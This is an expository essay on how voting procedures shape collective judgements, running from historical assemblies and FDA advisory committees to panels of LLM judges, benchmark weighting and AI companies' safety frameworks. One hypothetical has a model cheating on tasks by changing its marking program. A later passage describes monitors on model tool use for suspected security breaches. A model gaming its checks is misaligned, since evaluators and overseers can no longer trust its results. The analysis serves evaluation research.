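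A dispute over the unit of voting helped wreck the Estates-General of 1614. The third estate could vote by its 12 provinces or by bailliage, a smaller electoral district. Early in the session, a majority of the deputies, voting individually, decided to vote by province on everything except the election of a president and a secretary. In December, 10 of the 12 provinces approved an article supporting the king against the pope.

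The article came up again a month later, when most provinces were probably going to oppose it. Some deputies asked for a vote by bailliage. The assembly decided to keep voting by province, but the deputy who recorded this in his journal didn't say how it made that decision. During the vote, a deputy from Picardy interrupted to object that provinces with three or four deputies counted for as much as those with 30 or 40 bailliages. He wanted the assembly to choose a voting method again, but didn't say how it should make that choice. Afterwards about 120 deputies complained that the minority had won, and they obtained a compromise.

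This complaint suggests that a count by district would have gone the other way, but it comes from the losing side and nobody took that count. The same uncertainty affects an earlier vote, in 1576, on whether to restore religious unity "without war". Seven provinces outvoted five. The political thinker Jean Bodin, who kept a journal of the meeting, complained that Guyenne had 17 deputies and Provence only two. Guyenne was on the losing side and Provence on the winning one, so the result might have been different if the deputies had voted individually, but the sizes of two delegations aren't enough to show that it would have been.

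### Who writes the questions for drug committees

Expert committees offer better evidence when they hold many similar votes and publish them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on drugs and medical devices that are especially hard to evaluate. A meeting usually lasts a day. The manufacturer and the FDA present evidence, and the members discuss it and vote on questions the FDA has written. The FDA makes the final decision.

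The FDA can ask an advisory committee whether a product is effective, safe, or should be approved, so it can choose between a vote on the reasons and a vote on the verdict. It can also hold a discussion without a vote. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) advises officials to avoid leading questions and double negatives, and to give members the questions in advance where possible. A chair who wants to add a voting question should first check with FDA officials that it is suitable.

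The guidance also allows the chair or the responsible official to clarify and reword a question after a vote, then hold another vote. This can help when members misunderstood the question, but it also lets a designer see the first answers before deciding whether to ask again.

Wording may matter even without a second vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, examines 1,091 questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. With other measured differences held constant, the odds of a unanimous vote were about 2.5 times higher when a question was worded positively ("Has the safety of the product been adequately demonstrated?") than when it was worded negatively ("Does this application raise concerns about safety?"). The estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with no effect. The FDA may also have chosen negative wording more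 often for products it was already worried about.

### Voting in turn or all at once

Until 2007, committee members normally voted in turn, each announcing and explaining a vote before the next person spoke. The chair and executive secretary decided the seating plan, which determined the voting order. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

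The committees switched to simultaneous voting on 1 August 2007, according to transcripts Chan and Markou checked. The FDA (2007) announced draft guidance that November, and the final version followed in August 2008. Members now vote at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and explain their votes afterwards. The FDA wanted to stop early votes from influencing later ones. It rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public to know what each expert thought.

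Herding means following earlier voters against one's own judgement. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated how common it was from 10,466 votes on 813 drug questions. Votes can also agree because the evidence is clear, so Newham and Midjord used the simultaneous votes to estimate how often members would agree without seeing one another's choices. They then estimated how much more the sequential votes followed earlier ones.

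| | Newham and Midjord | Chan and Markou |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996–2014 | 1999–2016 |
| Products | Drugs | Drugs and devices |
| Unanimous votes, sequential | 48% | 45% |
| Unanimous votes, simultaneous | 29% | 26% |
| Main explanation for the fall | Less herding | Wider discussion before the vote |

The similar percentages are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the two studies cover many of the same meetings.

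Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that this changed about 9 percent of sequential votes. Temporary members were more likely to be influenced than regular ones (55 percent compared with 38 percent). In simulations of committees with these tendencies, sequential voting raised the share of unanimous results by 14 to 17 percentage points. Herding alone could therefore explain most of the 19-point difference in the real votes.

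Chan and Markou give herding a smaller role. They argue that members who expect to hear the others vote have less reason to question them beforehand. After the switch, members directed more of their questions to one another, and the quieter ones spoke relatively more. The discussions also covered more topics, as measured by how widely the words in each transcript varied in meaning. After adjusting for differences in products, questions and members, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* estimates that the new procedure reduced unanimity from 44.5 to 32.1 percent, and that wider discussion accounts for about half of the fall. The estimate for the rest is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the rest could also include substantial herding.

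A smaller study, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, examined votes by the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. It found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, the opposite of what herding would suggest. The pattern also appeared when voting was simultaneous, so the order of speaking may matter separately from the order of voting. But the study covers only one panel and leaves out unanimous votes, where the strongest herding would appear. This panel also held simultaneous votes before the 2007 switch, so comparing its votes before and after that year doesn't cleanly compare the two methods.

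### Whether the new procedure changed any recommendations

Herding can change whether a vote is unanimous without changing the verdict. The drug committees cast about 13 votes per question on average, so if 9 percent were herd votes, herding changed roughly one vote per question. When members voted in sequence, the average majority was 87 percent, or about 11 votes to two. Changing one vote would not reverse such a verdict, but it could reverse a close one. Herd votes may also have been concentrated in a few meetings.

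The overall figures don't show a clear shift in recommendations. Chan and Markou found that committees recommended 67 percent of new drugs before the switch and 72 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some recommendations may still have changed in each direction without affecting the total, but neither study identifies a drug whose recommendation the voting method reversed.

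The size of a committee's majority may also influence the FDA. The agency followed 97 percent of unanimous recommendations and 82 percent of majority recommendations. Part of this gap probably arises because committees tend to be unanimous when the evidence is clear, and the FDA sees the same evidence. But if officials also treat unanimity as a sign of confidence, a procedure that produces it artificially could affect the final decision without changing which side has the majority.

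Chan and Markou also present evidence that recommendations became more accurate. They checked whether drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved were later withdrawn or given boxed warnings, the agency's most serious safety warnings.

| Later problem | Evaluated before the switch | Evaluated after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (9%) | 5 of 145 (3%) |
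| Received a first boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| Had an existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

Safety problems have had less time to emerge in newer drugs. When *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* adjusts for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings is statistically significant. The estimate for strengthened warnings points towards a higher risk after the switch, but it is very imprecise.

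These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the voting method, because every committee switched at once, leaving no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. The fall in unanimity remains when Chan and Markou look only at the three years on either side of the switch, and when they compare meetings with the same chair. The evidence for it is therefore much stronger than the evidence for improved accuracy, which comes from a few dozen drugs and can't reveal good drugs that a committee wrongly rejected.

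### Why votes seldom reveal judgements

An expert's public vote can differ from what they think. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* analyses this problem theoretically, using the FDA's committees as an example. It considers members who want the committee to be right but also have a personal stake in how they vote. Because one vote is unlikely to decide the result in a large committee, a member who would be embarrassed to have endorsed a dangerous drug may vote no even if the evidence favours approval. Simultaneous voting doesn't remove this motive, because the FDA still publishes every member's vote.

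Changing the procedure can also change the judgements themselves. If Chan and Markou are right, members who expect to vote simultaneously learn more from the discussion and may reach different conclusions. A researcher then can't assume that applying another procedure to the votes from a sequential meeting gives the result that procedure would have produced. Even in Fulminante's case, the opinions show only what the justices' stated views imply under each method. The justices might have argued or compromised differently if they had known from the start that they would vote only on the outcome.

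Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often procedure matters. Scholars study *Fulminante* because the two methods of voting gave different answers, and they have much less reason to write about the many cases in which the methods would have agreed. If the methods disagreed in five of every 1,000 cases and scholars wrote only about those five, readers would find a conflict in every case they read about. The surviving accounts of the French Estates have a similar bias, because deputies were more likely to record a method of counting when someone objected to it.

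Both large FDA studies reduce this problem by covering every vote of a given kind, but the FDA chooses which products to send to a committee and tends to send the difficult ones. The voting method could have a smaller effect on routine approvals, because experts who find a case easy have less reason to follow their neighbours.

Selection can also make agenda control look rarer than it is. A jury that returns a single verdict may have the same conflict between reasons and outcome that the justices had in *Fulminante*, but nobody outside the jury room would know without separate answers from each juror.

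## How panel design and scoring rules change AI evaluation results

Unlike a jury, a panel of AI models can leave a record of each member's answer to every question, so a researcher can apply a different procedure to the same answers and see whether the verdict changes.

Language models now do much of the evaluation of other language models, because human evaluators are slow and expensive. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. A judge receives instructions and the material to evaluate, and returns one of several kinds of answer.

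| What each judge returns | Example | Common ways to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A label | pass | Majority vote |
| A choice between two answers | A is better | Majority vote |
| A score | 4 out of 5 | Mean, median or weighted mean |
| A ranking | B, C, A | Borda, Copeland or Kemeny rule |
| A probability for each possible score | 70% for 4, 30% for 5 | Average or multiply the probabilities |

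Suppose three judges put the probability that an answer deserves a pass at 90, 90 and 0.1 percent. The answer passes by majority vote, two to one. It also passes if the panel averages the probabilities, which gives 60 percent. But if the panel multiplies the three probabilities for each verdict, takes the cube roots and rescales them to add up to 100 percent, the probability of a pass is only 30 percent and the answer fails. This rule gives a judge who is nearly certain something close to a veto.

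Most studies of AI panels measure accuracy, meaning agreement with known answers or with human evaluators. Accuracy doesn't fully show a designer's power, because two equally accurate rules can make mistakes on different items and so give different verdicts on many of them.

### Nine judges and about two votes

The usual argument for a panel is the jury theorem, which assumes that judges make independent errors. Kohli (2026) tested that assumption in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

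For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors. It is 1 if both judges always go wrong on the same items, and 0 if one judge's errors give no clue to the other's. The average was 0.391. An average of k correlated votes is as noisy as an average of a smaller number of independent ones, and that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding similar judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

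| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody knows which judge is best without the correct answers. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5 percent of the time, so the panel still beat a judge picked at random. Kohli also drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and when all the models "err" on an ambiguous sentence, they may share a reasonable reading of it. But even on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the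 nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes.

Some obvious remedies reduced the number of effective votes further. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers lowered it to 1.93, and asking all nine judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different developers, so including models from seven companies is little evidence that a panel's judgements are independent. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

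*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) suggests testing candidate judges on a small set of labelled examples before forming a panel. Its method leaves out judges that add no information to the others and calls specialists only for the cases they help with. *JuryProbe* (2026) deals with panels whose members all miss the same false claim. When the risk of this is high, it sends accepted claims to be checked against outside evidence instead of relying on the panel's agreement.

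### Giving some judges more weight

Weighting Kohli's judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent, even though the weights came from items with known answers. Other studies report larger gains, mostly with panels that include weaker judges.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, estimates each judge's reliability without any human labels. The method assumes that every item has a true quality θ, and that every judge has a sensitivity α and a series of thresholds β. The probability that a judge gives an item a score of at least k is

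σ(αθ − βₖ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The thresholds allow for strict and lenient judges. A judge with a high α gives clearly better scores to better items, and its influence on the result grows roughly with α². If a judge's scores bear no relation to the scale that fits the others, its α shrinks towards zero and it has almost no say.

Ahn compared several rules for combining the scores that five judges gave to 1,600 news summaries. The rank correlation with human ratings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.52 for the mean, 0.52 for the median and 0.56 for AGORA. Dawid–Skene, an older method that estimates how often each judge confuses each score with every other score, matched AGORA on the full set. With only 50 summaries, its correlation fell to 0.53 and AGORA's fell to 0.55. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene estimates a table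 of 25 entries for each judge, while AGORA needs only five numbers.

AGORA also stayed accurate when Ahn added judges who gave random scores, so a designer would gain little by packing such a panel with them. Packing it with judges who share a bias could work better, because they would agree and might look reliable. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that in a simple model, it is impossible to tell from the judges' scores alone whether they agree because an answer is good or because it is, for example, long and neatly formatted.

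VoirDire rewrites some of the answers, changing their formatting, length or presentation while trying to preserve their quality, and has the same judges score both versions. Suppose adding headings to an answer raises two judges' scores from 6 to 8 and leaves the third judge's at 6. The content hasn't changed, so the increase measures the two judges' bias. VoirDire then reduces the part of the scores that changes with presentation, and tends to give the third judge more weight.

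Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, majority voting matched the human choice 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the best existing method and 64.6 percent for VoirDire. Across six datasets with two possible choices, VoirDire's average gain over the best existing method was smaller, at 2.2 percentage points, and on one of them an existing method did better. The designer also has to decide which features are irrelevant, and one who treats clear formatting as a bias will get different results from one who treats it as part of a good answer.

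A third method lets the weights change from item to item. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) uses each judge's full set of probabilities, so a judge that puts nearly all its probability on a 4 counts differently from one that spreads it across 3, 4 and 5. The method learns the weights from examples that people have scored, then multiplies the probabilities much as in the example above. Its average correlation with human scores was 0.38, compared with 0.30 for equal weights and 0.34 for the best single judge, though its lead over the best single judge could be due to chance. Across 16 test conditions, including six not in that average, it beat the best single judge in 12.

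Liu and colleagues also tested score ranges of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. Each range worked best for at least one of their 30 combinations of dataset and judge, so a designer who prefers one of these ranges can cite a result that supports it.

When judges return rankings, the panel's designers choose a voting rule to combine them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six GPT-4o and Claude models rank one another's answers, combined the rankings for each question, and used two measures of agreement to compare the results with the models' overall order on Chatbot Arena.

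| Rule | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge on that measure | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Borda | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Copeland | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Dodgson | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Kemeny | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Gao and colleagues recommend the Kemeny rule, which did best in most of their tests. But on this dataset, the Dodgson rule (which favours options that need the fewest changes in the rankings to become Condorcet winners) is ahead on one of the two measures. The gaps between rules are also small compared with the variation between questions, as the Pearson correlation for a single rule typically varied by about 0.5 from one question to the next. A model that is worse overall can give the better answer to a particular question, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the panel was wrong.

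### Changing the team and the method together

In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) varied which models were on a team and how the team settled on an answer. The three models on each team wrote separate answers to 42 tasks, ranging from debugging to medical ethics. An outside panel of three judges chose the best answer, the three members voted on it, or another model blended the three answers into one. Judges then compared the final answer with one Claude Opus had written alone, so a win rate of 50 percent means the team did no better than Opus.

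| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different strong models | Panel chooses | 81% | 61% |
| Three different strong models | Members vote | 50% | 51% |
| Three different strong models | Blending | 18% | 31% |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Panel chooses | 51% | 50% |
| Two strong models and a weaker one | Panel chooses | 93% | 73% |

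The original judges had also chosen the winning answers in the three panel conditions, so they were marking their own decisions. Two independent judges gave less impressive figures but put the five conditions in almost the same order. A varied team seems to help only if someone can pick out its best answer. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't include three copies of Claude Opus that voted or had their answers blended. Replacing the panel with a vote also changed both who chose and how they chose.

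### The same judgements under another rule

Maryanskyy and colleagues were testing ways to produce a good answer. Studies that keep the judges' answers and change only how they are used are more relevant to agenda control. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, provides an unusually large example. It uses the median score when all three of its judges give a valid one. *DLawBench* recalculated 168,383 of these results with the mean. In the two parts of the marking scheme that rely most on professional judgement, this would have changed more than half of the results by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

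Scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a median of 1 and a mean of 0.67, so an answer with these scores would pass a threshold of 0.7 under the median but fail under the mean. The benchmark also excludes any judge from the same company as the model under test and averages the two remaining scores. Excluding a judge that gave a 1 lowers the result from 1 to 0.5, while excluding the judge that gave the 0 leaves it at 1.

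Some accuracy figures also show the minimum number of verdicts that changed with the scoring rule. On Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items, majority voting was right 72.0 percent of the time and Dawid–Skene 70.7 percent, so the two rules must have disagreed on at least 13 items. They may have disagreed on many more, because an item that only majority voting got right offsets one that only Dawid–Skene got right. In Shin and Sala's tests on Chatbot Arena, the accuracy of majority voting and averaging differed by 3.4 percentage points, so at least 3.4 percent of the verdicts changed.

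The choice of judges can affect results more than the choice of rule. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the other 681, a designer who could let a single judge decide could have changed the verdict by choosing a different judge. The share of disputed items would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the set included many items on which people disagree. Maryanskyy and colleagues' three original judges assessed the same answers from the team of different strong models, and the team's win rate was 96 percent with Claude Sonnet as judge, 76 percent with GPT-5-mini and 60 percent with DeepSeek.

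Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54 percent from the other three, and the own-family advantage averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families. They report that panel composition changed 18.5 percent of the pairwise outcomes, relative to a panel balanced across families.

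None of these studies tests a designer's choice directly. To do so, a researcher would have to pick a target verdict for each item, search the procedures a designer might plausibly use, and count how often one of them produces the target from the recorded answers. The data already exist, and with nine judges a computer could try every possible panel.

### Judges who change their answers

With AI judges, a designer may be able to change the individual judgements as well as how they are combined. Awuni and colleagues showed each judge the same two answers in both orders. In 55.4 percent of cases, the judge picked a different winner after the swap. A judge that guessed at random would do this half the time, so the order was influencing the choice, usually in favour of whichever answer came first.

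The judges in that study were older open models, and stronger ones are more consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that, among eight judges, the more accurate ones reversed their verdicts less often. But even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, reversed 14.7 percent of its verdicts. A designer can avoid the problem by asking in both orders and recording a tie whenever the answers conflict. With judges like those in Awuni and colleagues' study, more than half of the comparisons would be ties, and the result would depend heavily on the tie-breaking rule.

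The judge's instructions also affect the results. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, keeping the answers fixed. Repeating the default set changed the outcome on 21.2 percent of the prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point. A set that asked for a verdict without any reasoning, and left out several other instructions, changed the outcome on 28.2 percent of prompts beyond the usual variation between repeats and lowered the overall score by about four points. A designer who can repeat a test and keep the preferred result therefore has much more power over a single verdict than over an average of 500.

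Some panels are less sensitive. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, a Qwen judge passed all but 67 of the 8,110 items that a DeepSeek judge had passed. The ranking of the seven tested models hardly changed from judge to judge, and most of the changes were between neighbours. However, two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, and *ARE-bench* describes labels from independent human evaluators as the next step.

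### Weighting the benchmarks

A leaderboard combines results from many benchmarks, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) analyses this as a vote on which model is best. The designer can change the weights without running any model again, so the profile of votes stays fixed. Suppose model X scores 70 in coding and 60 in law, while model Y scores 60 and 68. With equal weights, X leads by 65 to 64. If the designer adds a second law test with the same scores, law counts twice and Y leads by 65.3 to 63.3.

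*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) studies this effect in 148 benchmarks with developer-reported results. It gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. Because this can backfire when developers report different tests, it calculates the weights separately for each model. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) also addresses near-copies, and points out that benchmarks, unlike voters, have no automatic claim to equal treatment. A designer who uses unequal weights is therefore not obviously doing anything wrong.

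Several teams have tested how much their own leaderboards depend on the way scores are combined. In *FinTrace* (2026), which ranks 13 models on financial tasks, no alternative weighting reversed more than one of the 78 pairs of models, and the same three models always came top. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how models adapt their style to a prompt, had the same top four under every composite rule, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. *What Comes Next?* (2026) reports 18 rankings of 32 story-generating systems, each combining the same scores in a different way. All 18 were close to the original ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.905, but they didn't all have the same winner.

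*HandWorldBench* (2026), which tests models that predict hand movements, varied the weight of each of its six categories from half to one and a half times an equal share. Some models moved three places, but the leader on videos of real hands stayed first. In these examples, a designer could sometimes choose which of the leading models came first but could hardly have made a weak one win. The evidence comes from the benchmarks' creators, who have an interest in showing that their rankings are robust.

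The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a leaderboard's tests a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top. With 24 tests and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tests under the mean score, 12 under the median or pairwise majority, and 22 under the mean win rate, which is the average share of other models that a model beats. But the mean win rate normally gives the same order as the Borda count, so a leaderboard that adopts it to guard against developers also lets whoever chooses the listed models affect the winner, as the copied option did in Miller's example.

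### What counts as a success

Evaluators sometimes disagree about what a test result means. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 20, for example by changing the program that marks its work. Its success rate is 70 percent if the cheating runs count as successes, 50 percent if they count as failures and 62.5 percent if the designer leaves them out.

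Each way of treating such a run is defensible, but each has a drawback. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have completed the task without cheating. Leaving it out avoids both problems but discards evidence from the tasks on which the model cheated, and those tasks may not be typical. If a company requires extra safeguards for any model with a success rate over 60 percent, this model needs them under two of the counting rules but not the third, even though its behaviour is the same.

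Changing the test set-up can also change a model's score, but it works differently from changing the scoring rule. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a set of puzzles with the standard software that connects every model to them, and 90 percent with software its developer designed to help it keep track of earlier moves. The model behaves differently in the two runs, so no change of scoring rule could turn one result into the other.

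The designer's power here is in choosing which evidence to collect. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, since every model gets the same software. But in the release example, the evaluators also had to decide whether the tests had drawn out the model's full ability, and the higher score is more informative for that decision.

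## Who sets the procedures for AI evaluations now

The companies that build the most capable AI models also write most of the procedures for judging whether those models are safe. They choose the tests, appoint the people who review the results, and decide what to release. Some governments now require companies to publish and follow their procedures, but leave most of the details to the companies.

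OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe their procedures in enough detail to compare them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. Both are voluntary promises.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors.

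| Lever | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Staff test for the risks OpenAI tracks, and the advisory group can ask for more tests | Staff choose the risks and tests, but must cover a minimum list of risks |
| Evaluators | The chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group | The company's own experts write the risk report and other staff comment on it |
| Order | Capability tests, safeguards, advice, decision | Draft, comments, decision, notice to the board and trust |
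| Threshold | Test scores fixed in advance, then the advisory group's overall judgement | The company's judgement of whether a model meets a written definition |
| If reviewers disagree | The group's chair settles its advice, and the chief executive can decide without it | The chief executive and the officer decide, with no stated tie-break between them |
| Who can overrule | The board may reverse a decision | The board and trust must both approve in one kind of case |
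| Outside review | When OpenAI thinks a release needs it | Compulsory in one kind of case, and whenever the trust asks |
| Published | Tests, results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | A risk report every three to six months, with a notice of each redaction |

### One release under OpenAI's framework

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Several procedural choices can affect the verdict on a model like this.

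Somebody first has to choose which risks to test for. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through other policies. A model whose only danger was its skill at manipulating people could therefore go through the whole process without reaching a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements, does include harmful manipulation. But OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand, so the risk may still have little effect on the decision to release a model.

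Staff then run automated tests. Each has a threshold score, fixed in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. This stops anyone from changing the threshold after seeing the results. But no formula determines what follows if a model reaches the threshold on, for example, two tests out of four, so the advisory group has to judge the evidence as a whole. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. OpenAI tells them to use the highest settings, the best software available, and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

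The advisory group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. Whoever decides when to stop investigating can affect the answer, and so can the default while the investigation continues. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra without waiting for a firm conclusion, which came more than three weeks later. Under the opposite default, it could have kept its ordinary controls until the evidence was clear.

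Under the framework, the advisers' chair makes any final decisions for the group, rather than having the advisers vote, so the choice of chair can matter more than the balance of opinion. If the three evaluators in the release example were the advisory group, the group would recommend release if evaluator 1 were chair and recommend against it if either of the others were. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the chair and the members, who serve for one year at a time.

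Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how well each safeguard must perform. If each safeguard independently has a 95 percent chance of passing its test, ten safeguards will all pass only about 60 percent of the time. When all must pass, staff who leave a danger off the list, or cover several with one test, make approval easier. The advisory group can correct for this because it judges the remaining risk as a whole instead of counting passes.

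The group then recommends deployment, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It tries to keep any further steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs adequate safeguards during development, so the group has to consider them well before anyone proposes a release.

OpenAI's chief executive can accept or reject the advisers' recommendation, or decide without it. OpenAI rules out a "filibuster", in which the advisers block a decision by withholding their recommendation. The release can still go ahead if they can't agree or haven't finished.

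The board's power to reverse the decision creates another default, because the release stands if the board splits evenly. If releases needed the board's approval instead, an even split would block them.

OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but not each adviser's judgement. Outsiders therefore can't apply another procedure to the same judgements, as researchers can with a panel of AI judges. They also can't tell from the framework alone whether any of these choices changed what happened to Astra.

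Some of OpenAI's newer rules favour stopping work when a security breach is suspected. According to Help Net Security, automated monitors watch its models' tool use during training and testing. If they report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to continue. The rule covers tool use in training and tests for models at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol, and all tool use by Astra. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

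These checks also happen before a company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate measures for research, internal use and public release. If a company relies only on a final review, a model may already have done harm inside the company by then.

### Anthropic's two routes to approval

Anthropic's executives can usually approve a risk report on their own, and they also decide on any development or deployment that depends on it. The board and the trust see the report and the internal comments only after the executives have decided.

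If a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. A marginal risk analysis is an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already create similar risks.

Suppose the executives want to go ahead and the trust is opposed. If the report argues that the model is safe in itself, the trust has no vote. If it argues that the model is dangerous but competitors' models are just as dangerous, the trust can block the plan. The policy doesn't say who decides whether the comparison with competitors plays a major role, although that decision can determine the outcome. An author who wants approval has a reason to argue that the model is safe in itself. However, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models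 are equally risky.

Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. But the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the report leaves out too much, even if the other three disagree.

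Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any risk report. This substantially limits Anthropic's power to decide that the conditions don't apply, but only if the trust knows when to ask for a review. That is presumably one reason the company now has to brief the trust regularly.

### What counts as a highly capable model

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which can happen in two ways. The first is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI to make overall progress in AI at least twice as fast as both the rate otherwise expected and the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. This doubling must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

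Anthropic measures progress by combining growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently researchers use it. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, overall progress is ninefold. Twice that pace would mean 81-fold progress in one year, the amount that would otherwise take two.

Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress also make ninefold, but the field is moving no faster than before. Anthropic made clear in July 2026 that a case like this doesn't cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. The same case would cross the threshold if the definition compared progress only with what would have happened without AI.

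Anthropic's definition is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway progress. A critic more worried about how much a company depends on AI researchers might prefer the other definition. The choice matters in practice because crossing the threshold meets one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review. Anthropic has changed the wording of this threshold twice since February 2026 and says it has been hard to define.

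Crossing the threshold can also delay a model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it promises to hold back development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk is under control. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at this level have strong safety measures, it promises to match them or wait until it can. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one.

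### Google DeepMind's thresholds

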